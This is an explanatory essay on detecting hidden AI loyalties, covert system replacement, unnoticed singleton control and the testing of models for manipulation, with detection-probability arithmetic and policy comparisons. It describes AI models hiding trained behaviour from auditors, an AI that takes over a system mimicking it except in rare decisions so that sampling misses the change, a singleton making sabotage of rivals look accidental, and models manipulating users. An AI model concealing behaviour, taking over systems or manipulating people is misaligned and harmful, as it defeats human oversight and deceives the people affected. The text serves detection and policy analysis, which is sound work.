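The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with a model, and in 58.0% with the most effective extra tool. That tool had another AI write many different texts for the model to continue outside its usual chat format, where the model might reveal what it had learned to hide in conversation. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less.

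Success also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool raised the success rate above 80% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the benefit largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and then received the stronger kind of training against confession. A real conspirator would presumably choose whichever training method made the behaviour hardest to detect.

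The overall rates could be higher or lower than those of a real audit. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But it also started from the premise that every model was hiding something. In a real audit, most models might have no secret loyalty, and an investigator that always listed ten suspicions would wrongly flag many of them. More capable models might also hide their behaviour better, or recognise that they were being tested.

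### A replaced system can look the same

An AI that takes over another system has good reason to keep doing the old system's job well. Users would see the same name on the screen and get the same answers to nearly all their questions. The AI would behave differently only in the few cases where the old system would have acted against the AI's goals.

Suppose a system that approves government contracts now decides differently in one case out of 10,000. The chance that a random sample of n decisions includes at least one of these cases is:

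1 − 0.9999ⁿ

An inspector who checked 1,000 decisions would have about a 10% chance of coming across a wrong one, and would have to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. The inspector would also have to recognise that the decision was wrong, and a single odd decision could look like an ordinary mistake.

Engineers could also compare a digital fingerprint of a program's files, which changes if anyone alters the files, with a fingerprint of the original. This would reveal a replacement even if it behaved identically in every test. But authorised updates also change the fingerprint, so someone would have to check each update. Someone would also need to have recorded the original fingerprint in advance and stored it where the AI could not reach it.

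A sudden lack of disagreement between systems is another possible sign. If a hospital's ordering and billing systems used to catch 50 of each other's mistakes every month and now catch none, both may have improved, or one may have replaced the other. It can be easier to check whether people are still making decisions. Citizens could ask a ministry to name the official who made a decision, and if it could not, that might mean no official had made it.

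### Could a singleton go unnoticed?

The machine singleton Bostrom describes is an extreme example of control that leaves few signs, since it might do little more than keep the peace. He warns against expecting it to behave like a large human bureaucracy, which is rigid and tends to manage every detail. It might even encourage diversity if that helped it achieve its goals.

People who never try to do anything the machine forbids could plausibly fail to notice its control over their actions. For example, someone who doesn't want to start a war will never discover that he can't. But someone who tried to build a rival superintelligence would notice the machine's control, unless it could make every failure look like an accident.

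Repeated failures might eventually lead an observer who knew the odds to suspect interference. Suppose ten independent teams try to build a rival, and each would have a 50% chance of success without interference. The chance that all ten fail by bad luck is about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). In practice, nobody would know the odds for a technology that had never existed, and the machine could also discourage people from trying.

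Bostrom's remark about what such a machine could do shows that an absence of visible orders and punishments is weak evidence that nobody is in control. It does not imply that a singleton already exists or that one would choose to hide. Noticing a singleton might make little practical difference, because nobody could remove it. To prevent its control, people would have to notice the machine while it was still becoming a singleton.

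### What developers have to test

Some AI companies already test whether their models could manipulate people. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats "harmful manipulation" as a possible source of severe harm, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first release to outside users, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It also assesses later versions if they are much more capable. If the results reach an "alert threshold", which Google sets below the level it considers dangerous, it analyses the risk and prepares a response.

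*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the research behind these tests. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. It told AI models to manipulate participants' beliefs and behaviour, for example when choosing simulated investments or dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A model that failed to manipulate people about money in a test might therefore still be able to manipulate them about politics. King calls the company's threshold for manipulation "exploratory".

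Google's threshold covers only misuse, which the framework defines as people using a model to cause harm. A model that manipulated people for its own ends would fall under misalignment, where the thresholds concern stealth, awareness of its situation and the ability to do AI research. Google also requires its safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. The first people to spend months working with a persuasive model may therefore be Google's own employees, including those who decide whether to release it.

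The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess for their most advanced models. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

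In April 2025, OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its safety framework, leaving three categories. An early version had tracked it as one of four main risks. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The *Model Spec* (2025), which contains those rules, says the company will not allow anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

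The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had also disappeared from the list of risks OpenAI was still researching for the framework. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the earlier version.

OpenAI's approach could work well against a campaign that used its models to write thousands of fake posts, because the company can investigate the accounts. It is less suited to influence that builds up slowly among ordinary users who break no rules. By the time investigators suspected something, there might be few people left for comparison who had never used the model. A company can still find such people if it tests a model before release, but a short experiment cannot show how years of daily use would change them.
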